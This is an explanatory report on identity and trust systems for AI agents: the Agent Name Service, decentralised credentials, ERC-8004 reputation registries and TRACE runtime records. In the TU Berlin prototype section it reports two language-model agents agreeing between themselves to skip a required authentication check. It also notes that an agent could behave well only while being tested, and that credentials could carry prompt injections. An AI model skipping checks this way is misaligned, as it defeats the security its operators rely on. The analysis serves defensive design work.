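Under the draft, every change to an agent's software, even a one-line fix, requires a new version number and a new registration. An operator returning to older code must register it under a new number. The project's tools reduce all this to a single command.

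The version number is still only the operator's claim, because the registration authority never receives the code or a hash of it, and no hardware reports what is running. In their introduction, Courtney and colleagues say only that the mechanisms prove "which version was declared and when".

One problem ANS is meant to solve is that a supplier can pass a security audit and then quietly update its model, so that customers no longer get the audited software. ANS requires the supplier to register the update, but the supplier can hide the change by leaving the version number alone. All its certificates and log proofs would remain valid. The service's monitors would not detect the change either, since they compare DNS records and the agent's published description with the log. If the change were discovered some other way, the log would at least show that the supplier had not declared it.

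In June, the Linux Foundation also claimed that users could verify what permissions an agent has and whether its "code and operational history remain authentic and unchanged". The draft supports neither claim. Its log records registrations, not what the agent did, and according to the Agent Name Service's home page, each application decides what an agent may do. Courtney and colleagues list trusted execution environments and zero-knowledge proofs, which could provide evidence about running code, as future work.

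Operators can provide more information in an optional file called a "Trust Card", which may link to audit reports and a list of the agent's software components. In the draft's sample card, an outside auditor issues the security report, but the operator issues the component list.

### Checking a $50,000 payment

In the draft's main example, a company has told its payment agent to send $50,000 to another agent, which claims to handle invoices for a supplier. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid certificate for it. The draft defines three levels of checking, and each level includes the checks above it in the table.

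| Level | What the payment agent checks | What this can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The web certificate is valid for the host | An interceptor with no valid certificate |
| Silver | The certificate's hash matches the one in the domain's DNS records | A certificate issued to the wrong party, as in the DigiNotar attack |
| Gold | The log contains the registration | An unregistered agent or an altered log entry |

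Silver depends on DNSSEC, the signatures that protect a domain's records. If the domain lacks them, the payment agent has to ignore the published hash and fall back to Bronze. The registration authority warns the operator in this case but still registers the agent. At Gold, a thorough client also confirms that the latest log entry still shows the registration as active.

None of the three levels stops the look-alike. The attacker controls the look-alike domain, so it can obtain a certificate, turn on DNSSEC, publish the matching hash and register an agent. Registration requires a domain, a version, an address and a certificate request, but no evidence of a legal identity. The payment agent therefore needs to get the supplier's true domain from another source, such as a contract. An ordinary certificate check is then enough to reject the look-alike. Silver and Gold protect against rarer attacks.

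A verified company identity would help more. The draft includes an optional field for a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code that identifies an organisation regardless of its domains. The June announcement advertised support for these codes, but Le Fil IA reports that the newer documents have postponed it.

The log does offer some indirect protection. A payment agent could refuse to send large sums to an agent that registered last week, and a supplier could search the log for names that resemble its own. The entry would also be useful evidence after a fraud. But suppliers would have to keep checking the log, and the Fina certificates were in public logs for a year and a half before anybody acted on them.

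Confusingly, GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* also uses the names Bronze, Silver and Gold, but for badges that reflect how thoroughly somebody has validated the owner's identity, from control of a domain up to checks on the company. Under the draft, the level describes only what a particular client checked, so two clients can reach different levels with the same agent. A look-alike could pass the draft's Gold check without qualifying for GoDaddy's Gold badge, which would matter more in the payment example.

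### Who can withdraw a registration

The registration authority decides whether to suppress or revoke an agent. Other organisations may run monitors, but monitors can only report problems. In the draft's sample report, a monitor finds that a DNS record for support.example.com now sends visitors to a file called evil-card.json on another site, and it publishes a signed finding with its evidence.

The authority must not act on a report from a single monitor. Once it has a quorum of reports, it checks the mismatch against the log itself. If it confirms the mismatch, it first suppresses the agent by publishing an event that leads directories to delist the agent. The authority can reverse a suppression, but revocation is permanent and invalidates the agent's certificates, so an operator that wants to return has to register again.

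This protects operators against one malicious or faulty monitor. But Courtney and colleagues don't specify the size of the quorum or how to test whether monitors are independent, so two monitors under the same management might be enough. The quorum also gives monitors no power over the authority, which could decline to act even if every monitor reported the same problem.

Suppression is also weak. It removes an agent from directories, but the agent's certificates still work, and a payment agent that already has the address can still connect. The draft's list of registration states and log events omits suppression, so it is unclear what a client would see if it looked up a suppressed agent in the log.

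The draft's performance targets give a rough idea of how long an attacker would have. Monitors should detect a DNS change within 24 hours, and a revoked identity certificate should appear as revoked within 5 minutes. An attacker who changed a record just after a scan could therefore have

24 hours + *t* + 5 minutes,

where *t* is the time needed to gather the quorum, repeat the check and decide. The draft sets no limit on *t*. If it took eight hours, the total would be 32 hours and 5 minutes, which is plenty of time to collect payments. Some verifiers would find out later still. The newer documents let a verifier work offline, and Le Fil IA puts the worst-case delay for learning of a revocation that way at 2 hours and 10 minutes. The 5-minute target does not cover the agent's web certificate either, because the public authority that issued it handles its revocation separately.

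### What happens after a domain hijack

An agent's reputation can build up under its domain and carry over between versions, which gives people a reason to buy lapsed domains with good records. To guard against this, the registration authority repeats the domain check at every renewal and version change, and monitors watch for changes in the domain's registered owner. If a new operator registers an agent at a host where a different operator has an active registration, the authority must revoke the old registration.

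The rule makes sense when a company sells a domain, since the seller's agent should not keep speaking for the buyer. But it harms the rightful owner after a hijack. An attacker who gets into the supplier's account at its domain registrar and takes over its DNS records can pass the domain check, which tests control rather than ownership, and register an agent. The authority then has to revoke the supplier's genuine agent permanently. The draft sets a target median of under two minutes for processing an activation, and the rule includes no waiting period, notice to the old operator or appeal.

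So the authority is not allowed even to suppress an agent on one monitor's report, but it must permanently revoke the agent if a hijacker registers successfully even once. An attacker who only wanted to take a competitor's agent offline would need to control its domain for just a few minutes.

When the supplier recovers its domain, it can register again, and the same rule then removes the attacker's agent. The supplier needs new certificates and a new version number, since Le Fil IA reports that version numbers can't be reused. The log keeps a record of the whole sequence, including the change of operator. A cautious payment agent could hold large payments for a few days after such a change, though the draft does not require this.

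A delay before revocation would give the supplier time to object, but it would also let the seller of a domain stall the buyer. Somebody would then have to decide who was right, and Courtney and colleagues leave arbitration to a future paper on governance.

The rule could also disrupt a routine change of hosting platform. When a platform registers an agent for a customer, the record contains the platform's operator identifier, not the customer's. A customer that switched platforms but kept its domain would apparently lose the old registration as soon as the new one began, whereas an ordinary version change leaves both versions active while users move over.

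### What the registry reveals

Operators don't have to give the registry their code, weights or prompts. If an operator submits a description of the agent, the log records only a hash of it. But each log entry is public and contains the host, the agent's name and version, an identifier for the operator, hashes of the certificates and the time. Anyone can read an agent's full history without an account. Since every software change needs an entry, competitors can see how often a company updates its agents.

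A company can avoid this by running a private registry for its own staff or a group of partners. The protocol stays the same, but outsiders then have no log to check.

Verification also reveals information about the verifier. A payment agent that looks up a supplier in the log reveals to the log's operator which agent it is about to deal with, and when. Courtney and colleagues declare the privacy of queries out of scope for the registration authority. They recommend, but do not require, that directories adopt techniques such as private information retrieval, which lets a user fetch a database record without revealing which one. They also describe a form of encrypted connection that hides the agent's host name from anyone watching the network.

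A signed receipt partly solves this problem. The operator attaches the log's proof of registration to the agent's Trust Card, and the verifier checks it without contacting the log. But an old receipt can't show that the registration is still valid, so the newer documents combine it with a short-lived status token. Verifiers that want to keep their enquiries private therefore have to accept slightly outdated information about revocation.

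### How decentralised the service is

The June announcement promised a "federated framework" without "centralized control". This fairly describes how people find agents, because anyone can read the log and build a directory from it. It doesn't describe registration, which goes through what Courtney and colleagues themselves call a "central Registration Authority". They call both that authority and the log "chokepoints".

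Separating the registration authority from the log provides some protection. The log rejects any record that lacks a valid signature from a known registration authority, and the authority cannot rewrite what the log has published. If an attacker breaks into one of the authority's servers, the log shows which registrations that server handled. But Courtney and colleagues concede that these guarantees fail if the authority and the log operator collude, and the same organisation may run both. That organisation could then register an agent under the domain of a company that had never heard of the service.

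The main proposed remedy is to publish the log's root hash at intervals on a distributed ledger that neither party controls. Once a root is on the ledger, the log operator cannot backdate an entry or rewrite earlier ones without creating a mismatch with the ledger. Clients that compare roots with the ledger can also detect an operator who shows different people different histories.

Publishing checkpoints to a ledger doesn't prevent false registrations. Colluding operators can still add a false entry with the current date and publish the resulting root as usual. The ledger then locks the false entry into the record along with the genuine ones. Somebody still has to notice it, most likely the owner of the affected domain. The draft also sets no interval for checkpoints and doesn't require logs to publish them.

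Federation is the other remedy. An agent could register with one organisation's authority and have its record logged by another organisation, so that a forgery would require both. This would also end the agent's dependence on a single authority. Websites depend less on their certificate authorities because a site owner can switch to a competitor.

But federation would bring back the main weakness of web certificates. A dishonest authority could vouch for any company's agent unless the rules limited each authority to certain domains. Agents that receive calls would be especially vulnerable, since they can accept a caller's identity certificate without checking the caller's DNS records. The rule on competing operators would also be harder to enforce, because each authority assigns its own operator identifiers. A hijacker could register with a second authority without the first detecting a conflict.

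Somebody would have to decide which certificate authorities to trust. Under the draft, client software downloads the root certificates of all compliant authorities from a "Federation Registry". The draft does not say who would run this registry, but whoever did would have much the same power as a browser maker has over its root store. Courtney and colleagues leave the multi-authority system to future work and suggest that a standards body like the CA/Browser Forum govern it. That forum only negotiates rules, though, and browser makers, not the forum, removed Symantec and Entrust.

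Rudra (2026) reports in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* that a five-seat steering committee now oversees the specification. People from GoDaddy hold three of the seats. Ken Huang of DistributedApps.ai, who co-authored the original paper, and Michael Kantor of Hashgraph Online hold the other two. The committee must hold its first election within 12 months. After that, no company may hold half or more of the seats, which limits each to two on a committee of five. Meetings are meant to be open to the public.

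These rules would stop GoDaddy from dominating the committee indefinitely. However, they cover the specification and the code, not the registry's keys, so even a neutral committee could be writing rules for a registry that one company runs. The draft leaves stewardship of the private root key, disputes, fees and the allocation of names to a future governance paper, and the charter provisions that Rudra describes cover none of these. The home page makes the committee responsible for "escalated decisions", but that does not give a company a procedure to follow when it loses its agent's registration.

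Anyone can run a rival registration authority and log, since the project's open-source code includes both, but only clients that had installed the rival's root key would accept its registrations. If most clients use the root key that comes with the standard tools, the choice of default will matter more than the freedom to set up a rival. Eleven organisations now support ANS, among them Cloudflare, Salesforce and DigiCert, and the agent directory of AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, can check ANS identities.

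ANS's competitors put agents' identities into DNS in other ways. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes several, including one from Verisign. The Internet Engineering Task Force held a special session on the subject in July 2026, but the session had not yet led to a working group.

One of these proposals, Groundmark, has no central registration authority. The agent signs its requests, the domain's owner publishes the matching public key in DNS, and DNSSEC protects that record. A separate identity service confirms who the operator is and must disclose how it checked. Without a registration authority, a hijacker could not cause an agent to be revoked by registering at the same host, but a hijacker who controlled the DNS records could still replace the key. The design works only for domains that use DNSSEC, and verifiers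 would still have to decide which identity services to trust.

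## Agent credentials from many issuers, and registries on a blockchain

An agent registered with the Agent Name Service gets its identity from a domain name and a central registration authority. Other designs let an operator create an identifier for its agent without permission, then collect signed statements about the agent from organisations qualified to make them. An insurer might confirm that the agent is insured, and an employer might confirm that it is authorised to spend money.

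### Issuers, holders and verifiers

The identifier is a decentralised identifier (DID), a World Wide Web Consortium standard. A DID is a string, such as did:agent:123456789abcdefghi, that leads to a small file called the DID document. This file lists the owner's public keys and often an address for contacting the agent. Anyone with the matching private key can prove control of the DID by signing a fresh challenge. Many designs keep DID documents on a distributed ledger, a database that several organisations run together, so the owner can replace a key without going through a certificate authority.

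A stranger can learn very little from a DID alone, since a fraudster can create one as easily as a bank can. The useful information is in verifiable credentials, which are sets of claims about the agent signed by an issuer. The agent, as the holder, keeps each credential in a digital wallet and chooses when to present it. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the credential belongs to the DID the agent is using, and decides whether to believe the issuer. The issuer is not involved in the presentation, so it need not learn that one took place.

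### The TU Berlin prototype

Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, tested this arrangement at the Technical University of Berlin. They set up two organisations with two agents each and built each pair with different software, LangChain in one organisation and AutoGen in the other. The agents went through three stages:

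1. The organisation's deployment software gave a new agent a basic credential, which established little more than that it was an agent. Outsiders could not check this credential because they did not have the key of the software that signed it.
2. The new agent presented the basic credential to a colleague whose only job was to issue credentials. The colleague proved its own identity in return, then issued a richer credential.
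3. When agents from the two organisations met, each presented its richer credential and looked up the keys it needed on a ledger. The prototype used a test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia.

The language models controlled the whole procedure, which their system prompts described in plain English. They processed each message, selected which tool to call, and determined when to move on, while ordinary software created and verified the signatures. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues chose this design partly because a language model can interpret credentials whose claims are free text or images, so organisations would not need to agree on a fixed format.

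The tests used OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with 100 runs per model inside each organisation and 10 between organisations. GPT-4.1 nearly always succeeded between organisations and inside the AutoGen organisation. It often failed inside the LangChain organisation, although the prompts were largely the same. Some agents lost track of data they had already received, and others waited indefinitely after both sides had proved their identities. Several misspelt or dropped fields while copying a credential, which invalidated the signature. These failures wasted time but did not give anyone unauthorised access.

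In a worse run, one agent failed to authenticate itself. The two agents' instructions required checks on both sides, but they agreed that checking one was enough and issued the credential. A credential issued this way has a valid signature, so an agent at another organisation could not tell that anyone had skipped a check.

This happened once in more than 800 runs, but the experiment included no attacker, and an attacker could try repeatedly and argue for an exception. Newer models would probably make fewer copying mistakes, but a security check is still weak if two agents can persuade each other to skip it. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move credential exchange into ordinary code and have the model decide only what to share and how to interpret the claims. That would keep agents from skipping the check, but a validly signed credential could still carry a prompt injection in its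 free-text claims.

### AgentDID and the agent's current state

After a credential is issued, the agent it describes may crash, lose access to its tools or lose the conversation's context. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two checks at the time of contact.

The first check is a small test task. In the paper's example, the verifier sends a passage of text and asks the agent to summarise it, look up the date, and compute the passage's hash with a named tool, all before a deadline. The verifier recomputes the hash and uses a language model to judge the rest. For the second check, both agents hash their record of the conversation so far. The agent under test signs its hash, and the verifier compares the two hashes.

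The whole procedure, including the credential check, took about 13.5 seconds. Verifying identity took nearly half of that time, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain to respond. The system completed 0.07 procedures a second with one pair of agents and 3.25 with fifty pairs at once. The increase came from running more checks in parallel, as no single check got faster. Fifty pairs is far fewer than the millions of agents that Xu and colleagues have in mind.

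A correct answer to the test task shows that something with access to the agent's key is online and can do this task in time. It doesn't show which model did the work, since the agent could pass the task to a better one and return its answer. It also doesn't show that the agent will try as hard on the real job. Matching hashes show that the agent can still produce the transcript, but not that its model will use it. Xu and colleagues offer a proof that an attacker has a negligible chance of faking an agent's state. However, the proof defines readiness as behaviour the verifier can observe, so it does not cover an agent that behaves well only during the test.

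The credentials state which model an agent uses. Before signing, an issuer prompts the agent and checks its text for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the claimed model leaves in what it writes. This works only for models that have a watermark, and the operator can switch models after the issuer signs.

### KYA-OS

Companies are trying to turn these ideas into a common standard. In March 2026, Vouched, an identity-verification company, donated a specification called MCP-I to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body. A month later, the foundation announced in *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) that it had renamed the specification Know Your Agent Operating System, or KYA-OS. It is a framework for identity and delegation, not an operating system. For instance, it turns a person's permission for an agent to buy something into a credential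 with explicit limits. A task force of several organisations is refining the framework and building prototypes.

KYA-OS has three levels of conformance. Level 1 accepts the login tokens that companies already use. Level 2 adds full DID checks, delegation by credential and support for revocation, and Level 3 adds permanent audit records and management of the agent's whole life cycle. A product could conform at Level 1 without using DIDs, so a buyer should ask which level it meets.

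### Proving insurance without naming the client

Suppose an agent buys equipment for a dental clinic, and a supplier deals only with agents that have at least $1 million of liability cover. The clinic's insurer has given the agent a credential that lists the clinic's name, the policy number, the cover ($2 million) and an expiry date. If the agent showed the whole credential, the supplier would learn which clinic it was buying for. Selective disclosure lets the agent show only what the supplier needs.

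The simpler method uses hashes. The insurer adds a random value to each entry, hashes the entries separately and signs the list of hashes. The agent sends the supplier the signed list, the entries for cover and expiry, and their random values. The supplier hashes each entry with its random value, checks that the results are in the list and verifies the insurer's signature. The client's name stays hidden, but the supplier learns the exact amount of cover, unless the insurer included a separate entry for "at least $1 million". Two suppliers can also recognise the same signed list if they compare the ones they received.

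A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. The agent proves that it holds an unexpired credential with the insurer's valid signature, and that the amount of cover *c* in it satisfies

*c* ≥ 1,000,000.

The supplier learns nothing else about the policy. Each proof looks different, so suppliers can't use the proofs to link the agent's visits. Otsuka and colleagues call this property unlinkability.

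The agent can still reveal its client in other ways. If it uses the same DID everywhere, suppliers can link its visits. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues note that DID documents contain no identity attributes, but the sample document in AgentDID includes a web address for reaching the agent. A clinic that hosted the agent on its own site would be naming itself on a public ledger. The delivery address would also identify the clinic.

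### Finding out that a credential is no longer valid

The clinic might cancel its policy the day after the insurer signs the credential. The supplier can check for this in much the same ways that a browser checks whether a web certificate has been revoked. These methods differ in what they reveal and in how soon the supplier learns of the cancellation.

| Method | What it reveals | How out of date the answer can be |
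|---|---|---|
| Ask the issuer about each credential | The issuer learns which credential somebody is checking, who is asking and when | Barely, provided the issuer answers |
| Download a shared status list | The list's host sees that somebody fetched the list, but not which credential they wanted to check | The time between updates, plus the time the verifier keeps its copy |
| Use short-lived credentials | The issuer sees the holder renewing, but not whom it deals with | Up to the credential's full lifetime |

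A status list stores one bit per credential, 0 for valid and 1 for revoked, so a list for 100,000 policies takes 12.5 kilobytes. If the insurer updates the list every hour and the supplier keeps a copy for another hour, a cancelled policy could look valid for up to two hours, compared with up to 24 hours for a credential that lasts a day.

Status lists can also undo the privacy gained through selective disclosure. The supplier needs the credential's position in the list to look up the right bit, and that position is unique. Two suppliers could compare positions as easily as signed lists to find out whether they saw the same credential. The agent can avoid revealing the position by proving in zero knowledge that its bit is 0, but this makes the proof more complicated.

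A credential that lasts a day or less is reasonable for most purchases, because the insurer never learns which suppliers the clinic approaches. For a very large order, the supplier may insist on asking the insurer directly. AgentDID's verifier checks only the expiry date, so it accepts a cancelled credential until the lifetime chosen by the issuer runs out.

### ERC-8004: public registries for agents

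Credentials record the judgement of chosen issuers. A reputation system instead collects opinions from anyone who has dealt with an agent. In August 2025, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, in *ERC-8004*, proposed public registries for both identity and reputation on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that anyone can write to for a fee, and Ethereum's also runs small programs called smart contracts. The current design has three registries, each of them a smart contract:

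- **Identity.** Anyone can register an agent. The registration is a token that its owner can sell, and it points to a file describing the agent and how to reach it. Only the owner, or somebody the owner appoints, can update it.
- **Reputation.** Any account can rate any agent, except the accounts of the agent's own owner and appointed operators. Reviewers can attach proof of payment and can later revoke a review, though the record stays visible.
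- **Validation.** An agent's owner or operator asks a named validator to check a piece of work, for example by running the task again. Only that validator can answer, with a score from 0 to 100.

A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, required the agent to authorise clients before they could review it. The live contracts have dropped that requirement, which would have let agents avoid reviews from customers they expected to be unhappy. It also would not have stopped fake praise, because dishonest owners could authorise their own accounts.

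The identity and reputation registries have run on Ethereum since January 2026 and are now on more than twenty networks, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy. The validation registry, which is meant for high-stakes work, is not part of the official deployment because its developers withdrew it for rework. ERC-8004 is still a draft standard.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review on three networks up to 13 May 2026.

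| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviews with no declared payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

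Most of the registered agents are placeholders. On Ethereum, more than half never had a description file. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 accounts wrote all the reviews, an average of 387 each.

The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain. Xiong and colleagues flagged accounts whose first funds came from the same source. This suggests coordination, but a company that paid its customers' fees from one account could produce the same pattern. In the largest groups, they also found accounts that gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, which looks much more like automation than honest reviewing.

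### Why cheap identities undermine reputation

An owner can easily get around the one rule against self-review by opening a new account and reviewing the agent from there. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many.

The registry's summary function returns a plain average, and the contract accepts scores far outside the range of 0 to 100. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single rating of

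(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *τ*. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single score of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero.

Limiting scores to 100 makes the attack slower but not expensive. The number of perfect ratings needed to reach a target is then

*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*), rounded up.

An agent with ten ratings averaging 85 needs 10 × 5 / 10 = 5 perfect ratings to reach 90. At the median fee of $0.0027 per review on Base, those five ratings cost less than 1.5 cents. For the median agent on all three networks, one perfect rating was enough.

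So far, little money has been at stake. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments that Xiong and colleagues could attribute to it, and they did not test whether the manipulation cost anybody money. But the fee for a fake review doesn't rise with the size of the deal it helps to win. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that an agent that pays others based on such a score could put any amount at risk, because the registry doesn't cap losses.

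Bad reviews are also a weak deterrent, because an agent with a terrible record can register again for a small fee, and an owner can buy an established identity along with its good reviews. Sensible clients therefore have to distrust newcomers, including honest ones. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, suggest that new agents could put up more collateral or start with low-risk tasks. Their design, which nobody has built yet, would also keep separate records for each kind of work, so that 500 successful debugging jobs would not qualify an agent for a security audit.

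Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting the influence of accounts funded from the same source, and tying each review to a payment or a completed task. These changes would make manipulation harder, but proof of payment alone adds little to the cost of a fake review, because an owner who pays its own agent from a second account gets the money back. Attaching a payment receipt to a public review also harms privacy by showing which account bought from which agent.

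### Who can change the registries

ERC-8004's contracts have owners, although Singh writes that it puts its records "somewhere no single party controls". Each record may still be safe from the agent it describes. According to *UPGRADEABLE IMPLEMENTATION*, documentation in a copy of the project's code, all three registries have a permanent address that forwards every request to a second contract, which holds the program. The owner can replace that second contract while keeping the address and stored data in place.

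An owner could use this power to fix the averaging problem, or to change who may review an agent or who owns a registration. Singh advises developers to tie their software to the deployed contracts, since the standard may still change. But the program behind a contract's address can also change, so a careful verifier watches for upgrades too.

The contracts can have different owners on different networks. Chain.Love's *erc-8004-contracts*, a version for the Filecoin network, lists its own owner address and a separate team that manages it. For each network, a verifier has to find out who owns the contracts and whether one key can change them or a group must agree.

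Except through upgrades, the specification gives nobody the power to remove a fraudulent agent. This protects honest agents from a hostile registrar, but it means clients have to identify fraudulent agents themselves.

### Choosing which issuers to believe

A DID removes the central registrar, so nobody can refuse an operator an identifier. But the dental supplier still has to decide whether the insurer is real. A fraudster can create a DID, give it the name of an insurance company and sign a credential for $2 million of cover. All the signatures and the zero-knowledge proof will still verify.

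Neither prototype solves this problem. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues write that their agents have to trust both the ledger and the other organisation's issuer, and they leave open how to identify trustworthy issuers. AgentDID's verifier keeps a list of trusted issuers, and its security proof assumes that those issuers do their job correctly, although its subtitle includes the word "trustless". ERC-8004 clients also need a list of reviewers they believe, because its summary function requires the caller to name the reviewers whose ratings should count.

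Companies that know one another can write these lists themselves. For companies that don't, Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues suggest adapting the EU's eIDAS lists of approved providers.

There is a good case for lists of accredited issuers. A small supplier can't investigate a foreign insurer every time an agent shows up, and its software needs an answer within seconds. An accredited issuer has a supervisor who can investigate complaints, and it can lose its accreditation. Without these lists, the realistic alternative is often worse, because most verifiers would accept whichever list came with their software. The software company would then decide whom to trust, as browser makers do for websites, but possibly without the public rules and debate that browser makers have.

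The argument against accreditation is that it brings back a gatekeeper. Whoever keeps the list can shut out foreign issuers, or small ones that can't afford the audits. Official approval may also fail to reflect an issuer's recent conduct. Fina was on an EU trust list while its false certificates for Cloudflare's service went unnoticed in public logs. An accredited issuer can also follow every procedure and still certify something of little value. Financial regulators know how to supervise an insurer, but there is no comparable standard for certifying that an agent is good at security audits. Chishti and colleagues point out that there isn't yet even a standard way to describe what such a check covered.

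Accredited lists therefore make most sense for claims that somebody already supervises, such as insurance, company registration and professional licences. Each entry should state which claims the issuer may make, so that a listed insurer can't vouch for an agent's programming. Verifiers should also be free to accept unlisted issuers and reject listed ones. The freedom to reject a listed issuer may be the hardest to keep, because Article 45a restricts how browser makers can act against website certificates from state-approved providers.

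## TRACE: signed records of what an agent ran and did

Credentials and registrations describe an agent before it starts work. To learn what it did afterwards, outsiders usually have to ask the operator for the agent's logs, which the operator could have edited. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for a signed summary of an agent's session. Outsiders can use it to check which software and rules were in place and how many times the agent called a tool, without seeing the contents of those calls.

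OPAQUE, which sells software for running programs inside TEEs, developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*. OPAQUE introduced the format in June 2026. On 25 August the Linux Foundation announced that it would take over governance.

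The specification started at version 0.1, and by October the project's software was producing records labelled 0.2. That software is still a "developer preview" whose details may change. There is little public evidence that anyone beyond the backers relies on it. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE, a hardware-backed runtime evidence specification for AI* reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks from PyPI, the main public library of Python software, but automated systems often download the same package every time they test a program. In June, Converge Digest reported OPAQUE's claim that financial institutions were evaluating its related commercial platform.

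### A record for a payments agent

The project's software is a gateway between an agent and its tools. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP*, the agent sends the gateway every call it makes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway checks each call against a written policy, then allows it, blocks it or redacts part of it. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a record.

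AgenTrust's *TRACE* gives a sample record for a payments agent that made three tool calls. These are its main fields:

| Field | What the sample contains | Who supplies it | Does hardware measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload identity | A name under trust.example.org ending in "payments-processor/prod" | Whoever runs that identity domain, often the operator's own organisation | No |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, a version date and a hash of the weights | The operator or the model's provider | Not in the project's gateway |
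| Hardware measurement | The type of AMD chip and a hash | The chip | Yes |
| Policy | A hash, a version number and the mode "enforce" | The operator writes the policy and the gateway hashes it | No, but the chip signs a digest that covers it |
| Tool transcript | A hash and a count of 3 | The gateway | No, measured software reports it |
| Build provenance | The build tool, a hash of what it built and a security grade | The service that built the software | No |
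| Appraisal | The verdict "affirming" and the service that gave it | The appraisal service, which checks the hardware's evidence | No, it is a judgement about the measurement |
| Log reference | A web address in the project's public registry | The log | No |
| Signing key | A public key | The gateway, which keeps the private half inside the TEE | No, but the hardware's report can vouch for it |

The model field is the hardest to check. Anthropic does not publish the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an operator that calls the model over the internet can't hash them and could at best copy a hash that Anthropic supplied. The gateway's measurement covers only its own code, policy and settings, so the model could change without changing the measurement.

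The sample also omits the signed hardware report behind the measurement. Without that report, a verifier must trust the appraisal service. The sample's issue time, a count of seconds, converts to 23 June 2025, but its log reference is dated 23 June 2026. This is presumably a mistake in the example, but a real verifier should compare the two dates because software supplies both.

### What the chip vouches for

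The chip hashes the contents of the TEE's memory when the TEE starts. The gateway then hashes its installed code, policy and settings. On AMD and Intel hardware, it puts the result in a part of the chip's report that software inside the TEE can fill with any data. The chip signs the whole report, so its signature shows that software in this TEE supplied this policy hash. The verifier has to use the chip's hash of the starting memory to decide whether that software would have hashed the policy correctly.

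According to the October documentation for AgenTrust's *cMCP*, the gateway measures the policy before handling its first tool call. The June release made the stronger claim that no code ran before this measurement, which can't be literally true because some code has to do the measuring. A policy change triggers a new attestation, but otherwise one attestation can serve for 24 hours by default. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation at launch as well established and continuous attestation of running software as largely undefined.

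Some TRACE records are produced without a TEE. Developers can run the gateway on an ordinary laptop, where it signs records with no hardware proof. The October version's automatic setting also checks for a TPM before it checks for most AMD and Intel TEEs. A TPM is a security chip that stores and signs measurements but does not isolate a running program. AgenTrust rates the assurance from a TPM as medium and from a TEE as high. A verifier that requires a TEE has to check the platform field and reject records that list anything else.

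The policy's mode matters as much as its hash. In "enforcing" mode, the gateway blocks forbidden calls. In "advisory" mode, it logs them but lets them through, and in "silent" mode, it neither blocks nor logs them. A payments agent in advisory mode could repeatedly exceed its spending limit while its record showed the correct policy hash.

### Committing to a transcript

The transcript hash lets an operator keep its agent's calls private now and prove later what they were. Suppose the agent made three calls, with log entries *e1*, *e2* and *e3*. In simplified form, the gateway builds a chain with a hash function *H*:

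- *t1* = *H*(*e1*)
- *t2* = *H*(*t1*, *e2*)
- *t3* = *H*(*t2*, *e3*)

The signed record contains *t3* and the number 3. The operator gives this record to a business partner and keeps the entries. A year later, an auditor investigating a payment asks for the entries, repeats the three steps and compares the result with *t3*. If the operator has changed an amount in *e2* or left the entry out, the result will not match *t3*.

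This stops the operator from changing its account later, but the operator can still withhold the transcript. If it claims to have lost the entries, the auditor can't recover them from the hash. A contract or law therefore has to require the operator to keep the transcript and hand it over.

### Guessing a payment from its hash

A payment amount, like a short system prompt, is easy to recover from its hash by guessing. Suppose an operator publishes *H*("4812.50") for a payment of $4,812.50, and a competitor knows that the agent never pays more than $10,000. That leaves a million possible amounts, from $0.01 to $10,000.00, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second to find the match.

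The remedy is again to add a random value *r*, called a salt, before hashing:

*c* = *H*(*r*, "4812.50").

If *r* is 128 bits long, each amount has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible salts. At ten billion guesses a second, trying them all for one amount would take about 10^21 years. When the auditor asks, the operator reveals *r* and the amount, and the auditor recomputes *c*. The operator can't claim a different amount, because it would need to find another salt and amount that give the same hash.

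Each entry needs its own salt. If two payments share a salt, equal amounts produce equal hashes, and an auditor who learns the salt for one payment can guess the other amount. With separate salts, the gateway can also chain the salted hashes instead of the entries, which allows the same selective disclosure as in a credential.

### What a verifier learns without the transcript

A business partner that sees only the sample record learns that an agent with this name made three calls under a policy with this hash, and that the operator considers the data confidential. Records labelled 0.2 also list each call's tool, data class and outcome. This is more useful to the partner, but it can reveal business information, such as the use of a debt-collection service, even if the amount stays hidden.

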